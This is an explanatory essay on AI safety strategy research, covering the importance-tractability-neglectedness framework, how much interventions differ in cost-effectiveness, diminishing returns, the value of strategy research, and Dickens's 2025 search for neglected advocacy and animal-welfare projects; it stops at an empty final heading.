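# Strategy research for finding neglected AI safety interventions, and the case for public quantitative models

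## What do "strategy research" and "low-hanging intervention" mean?

Strategy research is research on how best to achieve a high-level goal, such as reducing the risk that advanced artificial intelligence destroys humanity. People who share that goal can put money and time into technical research, training newcomers, lobbying for laws or informing the public. Strategy researchers try to work out which of these to do, in what order and how much of each. Some advocates of strategy research want researchers to look for "low-hanging" interventions, meaning valuable projects that someone could carry out now but that nobody is yet doing on the scale they merit.

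AI safety is the field that tries to make AI systems safe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines safe as unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. Many writers use "AI safety" mainly for work against existential risks. *Extinction of the human species* adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk as a threat of premature human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse without recovery. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against drawing a sharp line between catastrophic harms and other harms. The choice of definition matters because a project that ranks high for preventing extinction may rank low for preventing fraud or discrimination.

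### Where strategy research sits

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson defined strategy research in 2019 as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". They wrote for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it, and they sorted the movement's research into five types.

| Type | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values research | What should we value? | Whether to aim at minimizing existential risk or at reducing the suffering of farm animals |
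| Strategy research | Given the goal, how can we best achieve it? | How to divide resources among existential risks, given the size and timing of each |
| Tactics research | Given the plan, how should we carry it out? | How to foster trust between the US and Chinese governments on AI |
| Informing research | What is the world like? | When human-level AI is likely to arrive |
| Improvement research | How can researchers do the other kinds better? | Which models to borrow from economics or computer science |

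Values, strategy and tactics research form a "spine" because each level builds on the results of the one above it. Informing and improvement research provide facts and methods for all three. "High-level" here means further from action, not better. Someone who skips the strategic level still acts on a strategy, but without having examined it. Rozendal and colleagues give the example of a naive rule to try to persuade influential people of anything that seems important.

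They admit that the boundaries are blurry. A study of national AI policy, for example, can both inform strategy and answer a tactical question. They prefer a broad definition of strategy research that includes the fact-finding a strategist needs. Their article also made the case for founding Convergence, an organisation dedicated to this research. That interest has little bearing on their definitions, but it matters more when assessing their claim that the strategic level deserves priority.

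### The four components

In 2020 the organisation Convergence Analysis divided strategy research into four parts: mapping the space, constructing strategies, modelling causality and prioritizing between strategies. A case from AI policy shows how they fit together. Much of the material below comes from *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* (Dickens, 2025), which reports on a three-month search, commissioned by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, for neglected projects. Dickens did not arrange the material into these four parts.

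**Mapping the space** means listing the available actions and their possible consequences, including bad ones. The goal here is to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI inclined to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. A first list might include alignment research, policy research, drafting bills, briefing legislators and demonstrating what AI systems can do. Convergence Analysis suggests extending such a list by looking for options between the known ones, beyond them and perpendicular to them. For example, a briefing built around a live demonstration is between research and briefing. A halt to training the most advanced models goes beyond a law that requires safety tests. Work on what insurers demand of AI companies might be perpendicular to both. On consequences, Dickens believes that much past advocacy backfired because talk of AI's future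 importance encouraged people to build it.

**Constructing strategies** comes next because interventions affect one another. For example, a legislator convinced by a briefing needs a text to introduce, and may lose interest if it hasn't been written yet. It therefore makes sense to draft model clauses before the briefing and to time both for a session in which a relevant bill is open.

**Modelling causality** means tracing how the package would lead to the outcome. Money pays for drafters, the drafters write clauses, a legislator adopts them, the bill passes, companies comply, and the tests catch a dangerous system before its release. This chain is a theory of change, and writing it out makes the weakest steps easier to see. Dickens cites California's bill SB 1047, which passed the legislature but was vetoed. He takes the near miss as a sign that a win is not far off. It also shows that a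 plan can succeed at every step until the last political one and still produce no law. A causal model can describe the steps in words or put numbers on them. An intervention model uses numbers to calculate an intervention's estimated effect from its cost, with the assumptions stated.

**Prioritizing** means comparing a package with others, such as spending the same sum on alignment research. Dickens chose policy advocacy, primarily because he judged it much more neglected. Convergence Analysis accepts both explicit calculation and qualitative judgement at this stage. It expects the best strategies to be far better than typical ones, by analogy with start-ups and researchers, but offers no measurements of strategies themselves. The four components don't have to run in order, since a researcher who finds a weak link while modelling goes back to the map.

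### Neighbouring terms

Rozendal and colleagues use "AI strategy" to mean strategy research aimed at existential risk from AI. "Cause prioritization" is broader, because it includes comparisons between whole problems as well as within one problem. Comparing whole problems, such as global health and AI, depends heavily on values. Prioritizing within one problem is mostly the same as strategy research.

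"Macrostrategy" is the most abstract of these terms. Bostrom pioneered the field, and the EA Forum's *Macrostrategy* entry defines it as the study of how actions today may influence humanity's long-term future. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours concedes in *Macrostrategy research* that this loose set of efforts has no single agreed name. Its examples include sketching how an intelligence explosion (a very rapid acceleration of AI progress) might play out and asking what a good future would look like. These questions are usually several steps away from anything a policymaker could act on.

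A search for low-hanging interventions is much closer to tactics, since it succeeds only when it names something a person could fund or do. Rozendal and colleagues used the example of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. They counted its choice of priority programmes as strategy research and its evaluation of single charities as tactics research, or research that informs tactics. By the same standard, whether training programmes as a class are more effective than policy work is a strategic question, while what one named programme achieves per dollar is mostly a tactical one. People who call for "strategy research" often want answers to both kinds of question.

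### Interventions, and how to compare them

An intervention is a specific thing that someone could fund or do to reduce a risk. The catalogue *AI safety interventions* ranges from formal guarantees and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) to governance. Interventions also vary in breadth. "Recruit AI safety researchers" is a broad one that includes the narrower "have an established researcher approach doctoral students in person". Breadth affects how interventions rank. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem, such as malaria, tends to look better than a broad one, such as global health, so a fair comparison needs options of similar breadth.

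The same framework supplies the standard vocabulary. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* entry, Holden Karnofsky developed the original around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. It has three factors:

- Scale, or importance, is how much good it would do to solve the problem.
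- Tractability, or solvability, is how much progress a given amount of extra effort buys. 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the problem a doubling of direct effort would solve.
- Neglectedness is how little money and labour already goes to the problem.

Cotton-Barratt defined them so that they multiply into a single quantity:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

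The intermediate units cancel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that completely solving a problem would lower the probability of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, that the world spends $100 million a year on the problem, and that doubling this spending would solve 1 per cent of it. An extra $1 million increases resources by 1 per cent, so it solves about 0.01 per cent of the problem. This lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, or a tenth of a basis point (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). The calculation assumes that every dollar of the doubling achieves the same amount. If returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, the first million solves more, about 0.014 per cent of the problem.

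The result is marginal cost-effectiveness, the good that the next dollar does, which can differ greatly from the average. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, as 80,000 Hours notes, but governments and large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so it is less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor. Neglectedness counts in an option's favour because people tend to take the best opportunities first.

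Some activities, such as a campaign that achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size, have increasing returns at first, and at that stage a shortage of money and staff is no advantage. To cover such cases, Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder have proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a measure of how existing work changes the value of additional work. The three factors were also a tool for choosing between problems. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation* describes assessing interventions as a second step, taken after a promising problem has been found. Applying the factors to interventions is a natural extension, but interventions on a neglected problem can be crowded, and vice versa.

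"Neglectedness" is used in more than one sense. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* uses it to mean how much good one additional person would do, which is closer to the product of all three factors than to one of them. The narrower sense, how few resources already go to a problem, avoids double counting when the factors are multiplied.

### What makes an intervention low-hanging

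A low-hanging intervention is valuable, feasible with present means and not yet under way at the scale it merits. All three conditions have to hold. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example of a huge problem that it judges highly neglected. One reason for the neglect is that many scientists consider ageing very hard to solve. Neglect is a good sign only if people stay away for bad reasons, such as giving little weight to future generations. It may instead mean that competent people have looked at an idea and dropped it because it does not work.

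A low-hanging intervention is one that reduces risk a lot per dollar, and it need not be easy. For example, an open letter might cost $20,000 to organise and lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.0001 basis points, while a legal drafting project might cost $2 million, tie up scarce specialists for two years and lower it by 0.1 basis points. The letter is far easier, but the drafting project reduces risk ten times as much per dollar, so it is the lower-hanging of the two, provided that a funder can actually hire the specialists. Difficulty still matters because it affects the cost and the chance of success, and sometimes the hard part is noticing the option at all.

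The figure of 0.1 basis points for the drafting project is an expected value, which is the sum of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. For example, if the project has a 2 per cent chance of getting a law passed that would lower the risk by 5 basis points, and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected value is 2 per cent of 5, or 0.1. 80,000 Hours scores problems this way, treating a 10 per cent chance of solving a whole problem as equal to a guaranteed 10 per cent reduction, but concedes that a risk-averse person might not value the two equally.

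Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the intervention and what would have happened without it. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that another group would have drafted the same law just as well and just as soon. Then the project adds only 30 per cent of its apparent effect, or 0.03 basis points. If nobody else would have organised the letter, the project's impact is three times the letter's, not ten times. A full account would also include whatever the other group does with the time it saves.

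### Two claims that can come apart

The case for low-hanging interventions is that strategy researchers should find them, because good options exist that nobody is taking, and should publish models comparing what the candidates achieve per dollar.

A grantmaker can support the search for neglected interventions without accepting the case for public quantitative models. She may pay people to look for gaps, then make decisions based on experience and conversation and keep her reasoning private. Even a public search doesn't have to produce a numerical ranking. Dickens assumed that an intervention's expected value can in principle be quantified, but for each project idea he gave a theory of change, a list of any organisations already working on it, and some pros and cons. Conversely, someone who doubts that many good options have been neglected may still want public estimates for the programmes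 donors already support, so that money can move from the weaker ones to the stronger. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen* proposes something in between, a live public database of interventions that would track how many people work on each and roughly how much of their time they spend on it. The database would show where labour is scarce, but not how much good additional labour would do.

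## Why search for interventions instead of getting on with the work?

Time spent comparing interventions could instead go to alignment research or lobbying for a law. People who favour searching argue that interventions differ greatly in how much good they do per dollar. They add that AI safety is a young field and has tried only some of the interventions open to it, so some of the best are probably still untried or barely funded. They conclude that finding one and moving money to it can do more good than putting the same effort into whatever the field already does.

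Someone can accept that the differences are large and still doubt that good options remain, or that anyone can recognise them before trying them. People who work on AI strategy disagree mostly about that last point.

### How much do interventions differ?

The best-known evidence comes from global health. In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, Toby Ord (2013) used a 2006 compendium that estimates what 108 health interventions in developing countries achieve per dollar. The unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which counts years lost to early death plus years lived with a disability, weighted by its severity. The estimates run from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. By these estimates, the best intervention does about 15,000 times as much good per dollar as the worst and about 60 times as much as the median. If a funder gave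 every intervention the same amount, the top fifth would produce 80 per cent of the benefit.

The gaps are also large within a single disease. Educating high-risk groups about HIV was estimated to be 1,400 times as cost-effective as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, an illness that AIDS patients develop. Ord warns that the true values may vary less than the estimates do. But even if the best intervention overall were ten times worse than estimated and the worst ten times better, the best would still be 150 times as cost-effective as the worst.

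In 80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), Benjamin Todd checked whether the pattern holds elsewhere. For each dataset, he compared the mean of the top 2.5 per cent of interventions with the median and mean of the whole set.

| Field | Interventions | Top 2.5% compared with median | Top 2.5% compared with mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health in developing countries (Ord's data) | about 107 | 52 times | 11 times |
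| Public health in the UK | about 200 | 120 times | 15 times |
| US social policies with a positive result | about 300 | 68 times | 16 times |
| Schooling in low- and middle-income countries | 41 | 220 times | 20 times |
| Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | about 20 | 18 times | 8 times |
| Schooling in the UK | few | 2.3 times | 2.2 times |

Most of these distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total, so the mean is far above the median. The mean is the fairer benchmark for a funder, because someone who picks at random gets the mean on average. The best interventions in the large data sets are roughly 8 to 20 times better than the mean, far less than 15,000 times.

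There are exceptions. The UK schooling programmes differ little, perhaps because the set is narrow and most of its figures average many studies. AidGrade, which collects evaluations of development programmes, found that effect sizes are roughly normally distributed. Todd replies that curing a fifth of patients of a cold has the same effect size as curing a fifth of patients of cancer, and that effect sizes leave out cost, which often varies by orders of magnitude.

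The US data also include about 70 programmes, 19 per cent of the total, that left people worse off. If a similar share of AI safety interventions do harm, part of the benefit of choosing carefully is avoiding them.

Todd discounts the measured spread because errors tend to inflate the top results and other funders have often already taken the best options. He guesses that the top 2.5 per cent of measurable interventions are really 3 to 10 times better than the mean, more likely near the lower figure. Adding interventions that nobody can measure in advance, such as research and lobbying, might widen the spread by another 2 to 10 times, though he says this second guess rests mostly on his impression of other people's estimates.

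Nearly everything in AI safety belongs in that unmeasured group. The table's figures all come from fields where somebody counted healthy years, months of schooling or tonnes of carbon dioxide, and nobody can count averted AI catastrophes. The case for heavy tails in AI safety is therefore an extrapolation from those fields, supported by one argument. Effectiveness is a product of several factors, so differences in those factors multiply. If two projects differ threefold in each of four factors (cost, chance of success, size of the effect and how long it lasts), and one project is better on all four, it is 81 times as good. Usually each project is better on some factors and worse on others, so most gaps are much smaller, but a few will be very large.

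Todd also thinks the choice of problem matters more than the choice of solution, and that problems often differ a hundredfold or a thousandfold. A donor who has already settled on AI risk can expect only the smaller gain from choosing well among solutions to it.

### Why the next dollar does more in a neglected area

Large differences between options don't help a new donor if earlier donors have already funded all the good ones. This has partly happened in global health, for example with mass immunisation. Fewer people have looked for options in AI safety, and for less time. People can also overlook an idea for years even when it requires no new knowledge. Backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, is a fairly direct use of calculus, but its modern form dates only from about 1970, and it was first applied to neural networks in about 1982.

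The usual way to put a number on the advantage of a neglected area comes from a pair of essays that Cotton-Barratt wrote for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed a "law of logarithmic returns": in an area with many different problems, each doubling of total resources brings about the same additional benefit. Cotton-Barratt derives it by assuming that the problems range from easy to thousands of times harder, with about as many costing between $10,000 and $100,000 to solve as between $100,000 and $1 million. He also assumes that harder problems don't bring bigger benefits on average. If people solve the easy ones first, they need ten times as much money to get through each new batch, and each batch is worth about the same. In symbols:

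total value = importance × log(spending)

value of the next dollar = importance ÷ spending

"Importance" here means the good done by a given percentage increase in an area's resources, so it includes tractability. If one area receives $100 million and an equally important one receives $5 million, the next dollar does twenty times as much good in the smaller area. If the larger area is four times as important, the next dollar still does five times as much good in the smaller one.

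Some evidence fits the rule. Spending on drug development has grown exponentially in the United States while the number of newly approved drugs has grown roughly in a straight line, as we would expect if returns were logarithmic. In 1978, Nicholas Rescher reported the same pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. But Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to fail at the very start and the very end of a field. He cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well such a count tracks progress.

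The shape of the curve matters a great deal for neglected areas. *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* discusses a family of rules in which the next dollar's value is inversely proportional to spending raised to some exponent. An exponent of 1 gives logarithmic returns, and 0.5 gives the square-root pattern. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used 0.375 in 2021 to model GiveWell's returns, though it has since written that it treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default. The two areas in the example compare as follows.

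| Exponent | Smaller area's advantage at equal importance | Its advantage if the larger area is four times as important |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 20 times | 5 times |
| 0.5 (square root) | 4.5 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.375 | 3.1 times | 0.8 times |

The crowded area is the better choice in the bottom row. AI safety is a young field, so the middle row may describe it better than the top row. If so, a twentyfold gap in spending is a much weaker reason to choose the less crowded area than it seems.

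The logarithmic rule also fits awkwardly with the claim that a few interventions are far better than the rest. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the benefits of solving different problems are not too heavy-tailed, because a single discovery much larger than the next would make returns jump instead of diminishing smoothly. The two ideas are compatible if interventions differ mainly in cost. If they differ mainly in benefit, a donor learns little from total spending and needs to know whether someone has already funded the one exceptional project.

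In some areas returns rise before they fall. Donny Feng attributes this to network effects, large upfront investments and learning by doing, and gives solar power as an example. Investors put $386 billion into renewable energy, mostly solar, in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, and he argues that each new investment still makes the others more valuable. *Against neglectedness* makes a related objection, that work on some causes achieves little until the final pieces are in place. The last $1 million spent on a campaign for a law, for instance, may be worth more than the first. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* adds that even if returns diminished in every area, the more neglected area would not necessarily be better. Low spending is a reason to look at an area, but a donor still needs to know what the money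 would achieve there.

### What is strategy research worth?

In *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on advanced AI, Bostrom argued that analysis is especially valuable when people are deeply uncertain about the basics. Rozendal and colleagues quote his remark that "for many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign". He meant that people don't know whether an increase in something, such as the rate of progress in computer hardware, would be good or bad. Suppose that a public campaign has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 1 basis point and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by 1 basis point. A funder who runs the campaign without knowing which it will do can expect a reduction of 0.2 basis points. A funder who could find out beforehand would run it only if it lowered the risk, and could expect a reduction of 0.6 basis points.

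Research seldom gives such clean answers, and it costs money. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, minus the cost of learning it. Suppose funders have $100 million for AI safety and spend $1 million of it on strategy research. The research has a 20 per cent chance of finding work three times as good as the usual kind and persuading funders to move $10 million to it. That $10 million would do as much good as $30 million of ordinary work, a gain of $20 million. A 20 per cent chance of this gain is worth $4 million, or $3 million after subtracting the cost. With a 5 per cent chance of success, the expected gain would be $1 million and the research would break even.

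The numbers are invented, but they show what the answer depends on:

expected gain = chance of success × money moved × (how many times better − 1)

If the new work is only one and a half times as good, the gain falls to $1 million, which just covers the cost of the research. In a field that spends $10 million in total, where success would move $1 million, the same study loses money because the gain shrinks to $0.4 million and the cost stays the same. If funders would have found the better work by themselves a year later, the study adds only one year of the improvement.

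Rozendal and colleagues also tried to identify when in a field's development this kind of research is worthwhile. They propose that the total value of research at each level (values, strategy, tactics) follows an S-curve over time. Progress is slow at first because people are unsure of their values and nobody has separated the questions from one another. It speeds up as each answer raises several new questions worth asking. Eventually the big questions are solved or known to be intractable, and another hour of research does more good one level down, on tactics. Their rule of thumb is to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". In 2019 they judged that for existential risk this level was strategy, since most people working on the problem agreed on the goal but not on how to reach it.

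They offer the S-curve as a model and give no data for it. They call for more strategy research because the field is immature, but a very immature field is on the flat first part of the curve, where extra research brings little immediate gain. Their argument therefore requires either that strategy research was already close to the steep part or that early work brings the steep part nearer.

### Dafoe's and Daniel's doubts

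Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave newcomers nearly the opposite advice, which Rozendal and colleagues fairly quote in a footnote. He told them to get a feel for the research landscape instead of hunting for the highest-leverage, most neglected problem, because he thought people were too unsure which core problems were precise and modular enough to focus on. This makes sense for someone starting out, who can soon learn whether they are good at the work by picking up any tractable question. They could spend a year looking for the best question without finding it or learning whether they are good at the work.

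A funder is in a different position because she has to divide the money somehow, so she will rank options whether or not anyone studies the ranking. Dafoe's advice also overlaps with what strategy researchers do, since getting a feel for the landscape is a loose form of mapping it. But he rejects the expectation that a search can identify the top problem in advance. If he is right, heavy tails don't help the searcher, just as a lottery's extremely heavy tail doesn't help anyone win more by studying the tickets beforehand.

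The researcher Max Daniel raised a harder objection in the comments on Rozendal and colleagues' article. He agreed that people face a great deal of strategic uncertainty but doubted that more strategy research would reduce it. He thought that only a little useful strategy research could be done without data or tactical knowledge, and that effective altruists had already done most of it on existential risk. Many important considerations were still "out there", in his view, but this kind of research could not reliably find them. He noted that institutions such as the Future of Humanity Institute had put substantial resources into strategy research, and said that if more of it were valuable, he would have expected to be able to name more valuable results from the previous five years. He did credit it with some insights, such as that the existential risk from human activity is far larger than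 the risk from nature.

David Kristoffersson, who co-wrote the article, agreed that strategy research without any data or tactics was hopeless, but said that a modest amount of both could support valuable work. He added that research had produced the whole cluster of ideas about existential risk. Daniel accepted that it had, but did not expect this to happen again. Daniel had also compared useful strategic work to executives debating in a meeting. Siebe Rozendal replied that executives draw on research by employees and consultants and can use profit to judge whether a strategy works, while people trying to reduce existential risk have no such signal.

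These people place the research at different points on the S-curve. Dafoe describes a field still at the beginning, before researchers have divided the problems into pieces that someone can work on. Convergence, for which Rozendal and colleagues wrote, expected the steep middle. Daniel thought abstract strategy research had already reached the flat top.

Daniel did, however, think he could name between 10 and 100 "easy wins" in fact-finding, including better data on the inputs and outputs of AI research, a list of capability milestones for forecasters, and interviews with US officials about how they understand AI. He expected such work to need expertise in an existing field or an entrepreneur's initiative. He was also enthusiastic about research that would directly help a large grantmaker divide its money. So his objection applies to asking in the abstract how to divide resources among risks,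 and has little force against a search that starts from particular projects, organisations and budgets.

### "Meta" work, short timelines and unused findings

Some donors distrust "meta" work, meaning work on how to do the work. Money can pass through several layers of advisers, evaluators and coordinators before it reaches anyone working directly on AI, and each layer is easy to justify and hard to check. Dickens moved partly in this direction in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), giving less priority than before to global priorities research, which compares whole problems and approaches, and more to existential risk. But his stated reason was that he had previously neglected existential risk on emotional grounds, which is little evidence about the merits of comparing interventions. The following year he searched for neglected AI safety projects himself. The executive summary, which Rethink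 Priorities prepared and Dickens revised, calls for "repeated fast, rigorous scans of the field".

Such a scan is only one step away from action, because a funder can read the list and fund something on it. Research into how to do strategy research is two steps away, so the suspicion is more reasonable there. Rozendal and colleagues concede that a strategy project's value is hard to judge even after it has finished, and suggest evaluating research organisations to limit the waste. An easy way to check a search is to ask a year later whether anybody started or funded a project because of it.

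A more pressing worry is time. Rozendal and colleagues accept that the sooner someone expects human-level AI, the stronger the case for acting on present best guesses. In 2019 they were reluctant to do so because they were very unsure about timelines, hasty actions such as raising the alarm without nuance can do lasting harm, and many promising strategies need years to work. They also accepted that other people's actions can require a quick response. If a government is about to adopt a bad AI policy that would be hard to reverse, waiting for a better analysis may mean losing the chance to stop it.

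Extending the value-of-information example shows how much timing matters. Suppose a successful study redirects $10 million every year from its completion until advanced AI arrives, so each remaining year is worth an expected $4 million. A one-year study is worth $36 million if AI is ten years away and $8 million if it is three years away. A two-year study is worth nothing if AI is two years away. As timelines shorten, slow, foundational research therefore stops being worthwhile long before a three-month search does. Spending $1 million on the study also leaves the other $99 million available for existing work, so most of the field can carry on while a few people look for something better. Dickens reached his conclusion assuming that transformative AI may be a decade or less away.

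The last objection is that findings go unused. Rozendal and colleagues raise the possibility that people already know enough to act, but too few are willing and able to. In that case, money would do more good if spent on lobbying influential people or helping sensible people gain influence. They reply that nobody can easily predict whether a finding will change what others do, and that building influence may take decades too. This reply is weak because the expected value of research is proportional to the chance that someone adopts its findings, and that chance remains unknown. If funders would ignore half of all good findings, a study with a 20 per cent chance of producing one has only a 10 per cent chance of moving any money. Dickens likewise thinks that technical and policy research reduces risk only if someone adopts the results.

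The objection is much weaker when a funder commissions the search, because she has said what she wants to know and can act on the answer without persuading anyone else. Researchers who publish for anyone interested have to find readers with budgets and then convince them.

### Has Convergence or Daniel turned out to be right?

Daniel noted in 2019 that he and Convergence were making different predictions, and invited Convergence to prove him wrong by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson accepted but warned that foundational research may need time. Neither said what would count as valuable, so there is no clear way to tell from the years since who was right.

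Strategic uncertainty remained in 2024. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the field should do. The interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected, and concluded that the field seems more split on many important questions than an outsider might infer. Seventeen interviews can't settle what this disagreement implies for strategy research. Convergence could take it as a sign that the work it called for in 2019 was still needed, while Daniel could answer that the questions were still open after five more years of thinking because research cannot close them.

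Convergence Analysis's four-part division of strategy research, from 2020, is a method rather than a discovery about AI risk. Dickens's 2025 search named particular projects that someone could fund. He found them by going through 34 areas of work and 77 organisations, which is much closer to the fact-finding Daniel recommended than to an abstract theory of how to divide resources. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that Daniel was more right than Convergence about abstract strategy research. The case for concrete searches is stronger than the case for either side's general theory, because Daniel favoured such searches from the start and Convergence never opposed them.

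## What have searches and expert surveys turned up?

Dickens's 2025 search is a good test case because he gave reasons for the projects he chose and for those he didn't choose. Other people have screened hundreds of ideas in a few weeks, mapped who works on what, or backed several unusual ideas at once. Three groups of researchers have asked experts for ratings instead.

### How Dickens narrowed the field

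Rethink Priorities had asked for a broad review of AI safety and governance, but Dickens had only three months and chose to review two areas instead: advocacy about existential risk from AI, and making transformative AI (AI able to change society radically) go well for animals. He did not study all 34 areas of work in equal depth, spending only an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral thesis. He had no background in policy, though he spoke to people who work in it.

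He narrowed the field before he listed any ideas. He dropped technical research because companies and philanthropists already put much more money into it than into policy. Several grantmakers were also inviting proposals for neglected technical work, and he doubted he would spot anything they had missed. He then chose advocacy over policy research, because he thought people already had some idea of which rules would help and too few were pressing for them. He spent little time on which rules to press for, since many are compatible and one bill could include safety tests, limits on training and export controls.

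That left several problems other than misalignment, including the welfare of digital minds, the misuse of AI and the gradual disempowerment of humanity. Dickens considered them extremely important and more neglected than misalignment, but he set them aside. He reasoned that either transformative AI can help solve them, so there is little point in working on them now, or it can't, and there is not enough time to solve them before it arrives. Working on them now could still make sense if timelines are long enough for progress but short enough that the work has to start now. He thought this unlikely, but admitted that he had not given it much thought and was quite uncertain about the decision to set these problems aside. He kept animal welfare, which belongs in the same group, because he could see things that someone might do about it.

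He collected ideas only after that, from earlier lists, the work of existing organisations and whatever he had come across over about six months. Because of this order, an idea in technical safety or AI misuse had almost no chance of reaching the final list, however good it was. His list therefore compares projects within two areas and can't show that those areas are better than the rest.

### The four projects he picked

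Dickens did not rank his four top projects against one another.

| Project | Who was working on it | Main argument for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to policymakers about existential risk from AI | Seven organisations, some with one full-time person or less on the task | Policymakers have far more power over policy than the public | Most factors that researchers have studied do not predict whether lobbying succeeds |
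| Write bills aimed at existential risk | Three organisations, one of them mostly defunct | A legislator is more likely to sponsor a finished bill than to write one | What the bill should contain depends on disputed beliefs about AI risk |
| Persuade AI companies to train models to be friendlier to animals | Two organisations | Companies are open to outside views on their models' values, and one leading company already used an animal-welfare benchmark | Current training methods may not work on superintelligent AI |
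| Find or assess plans for animal welfare after transformative AI | Nobody on exactly this | A few months of research might produce usable ideas | Earlier research mostly failed to find ideas that work on short timelines |

The lobbying research did find one fairly good predictor of success, the number of former government policymakers an organisation employed as lobbyists. Dickens concluded that AI safety groups should try to hire such people.

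He would have liked to recommend pushing for an international treaty, but did not know how anyone would do it. He also passed over petitions because of their low marginal value, since he thought past ones had helped but another would add little.

He also considered support for LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites that many projects rely on. In his toy calculation, LessWrong makes each of ten kinds of safety work 20 per cent better. If each kind is worth one point on average, work on the site is worth two points, while good policy work is worth five. But he assumed the five, so the result mostly reflects his preference for policy work. He expected that one or two of the ideas he had passed over were among the best, but he didn't know which.

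### How strong is the evidence of neglect?

The main statistic behind the case for advocacy is Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three times as many governance researchers as governance advocates. Green-Lowe had run the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, so he had an interest in the result, but anyone can check it by repeating the count.

The executive summary gives a more extreme figure, that putting safety ideas into practice receives less than 10 per cent as much money as all research. But Dickens writes in the body of the report that he made no serious attempt to measure how much money goes to each. Both figures could be right, because the earlier one compares people within governance and this one compares money across technical and policy research.

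A donor can't tell from either figure what another advocate would achieve. If advocacy and policy research are equally important and tractable, a threefold gap makes the next advocate three times as valuable as the next researcher under the logarithmic rule, but only 1.7 times as valuable under the square-root pattern. Dickens had more direct evidence about drafting bills, though only from one person, who had helped write AI legislation. That person told him that few people do this work and wished that more did.

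Dickens's argument for animals, which he called "an extremely basic case", depends even more on how quickly returns diminish. He supposed an 80 per cent chance that AI aligned with human values will be good for animals, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of a bad outcome. Work on this problem gets much less than 20 per cent as much money as AI safety, and less than 5 per cent according to the summary. If cost-effectiveness falls in proportion to the money already invested, as the logarithmic rule assumes, the next dollar does more for animals. At 5 per cent, that dollar is four times as valuable as a dollar for AI safety under the logarithmic rule, but 0.9 times as valuable under the square-root pattern. The comparison also assumes that the two problems are equally tractable and that a bad future for animals is at least as bad as extinction.

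### Which verdicts depend on timelines and alignment?

Dickens preferred strong recommendations that depend on his own beliefs to weak ones that everyone could accept. His recommendations depend most on his belief about timelines. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 25 to 75 per cent, though the summary gives the same range for five to ten years. He thought the ideal way to govern AI would be to spend 10 to 20 years developing a field of policy research and then advocate whatever consensus emerged, but on his timelines the consensus would probably come too late. He added that work suited to short timelines would be neglected even if their probability were only 10 per cent, so his case for doing some of this work does not depend much on his exact estimate. But someone who expects AI to take 25 years has much less reason to put advocacy ahead of research. The dilemma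 that ruled out digital minds and misuse also loses its force on that timeline.

Dickens was more hopeful about policy than about technical research partly because he thought researchers were nowhere close to solving alignment, whereas it was less clear what good regulation would take. He doubts that present methods will work on superintelligence, and if they fail, he expects an AI that is friendly to neither humans nor animals. The project to train models to be friendlier to animals would therefore help mostly in futures he considers unlikely, apart from the contacts it might build between animal advocates and AI companies. A donor who expects present methods to carry over to superintelligent AI would rate both technical research and this project more highly.

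Advocacy for regulation also has to be worth the delay it causes. Some people object that slower AI means later medical advances, or that AI is needed to prevent other catastrophes. Dickens replied that extinction would be far worse than a few decades' delay, and that people who study existential risk mostly put the risk from AI at 10 to 100 times the total from other sources. The first reply assumes that future generations matter about as much as present ones.

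He was less sure whether advocacy backfires. His review of research on protests had found that peaceful protests increase public support, and he inferred that milder forms of advocacy are unlikely to do harm. He admitted he had no direct evidence for that inference. Some people he respects believe that advocacy backfires by default, and he did not understand why they believe this.

Of the four projects, drafting bills depends least on his beliefs. People who disagree about timelines or alignment would want different clauses, but most of those who favour any regulation could use more drafters.

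### What happened to the gaps by late 2026?

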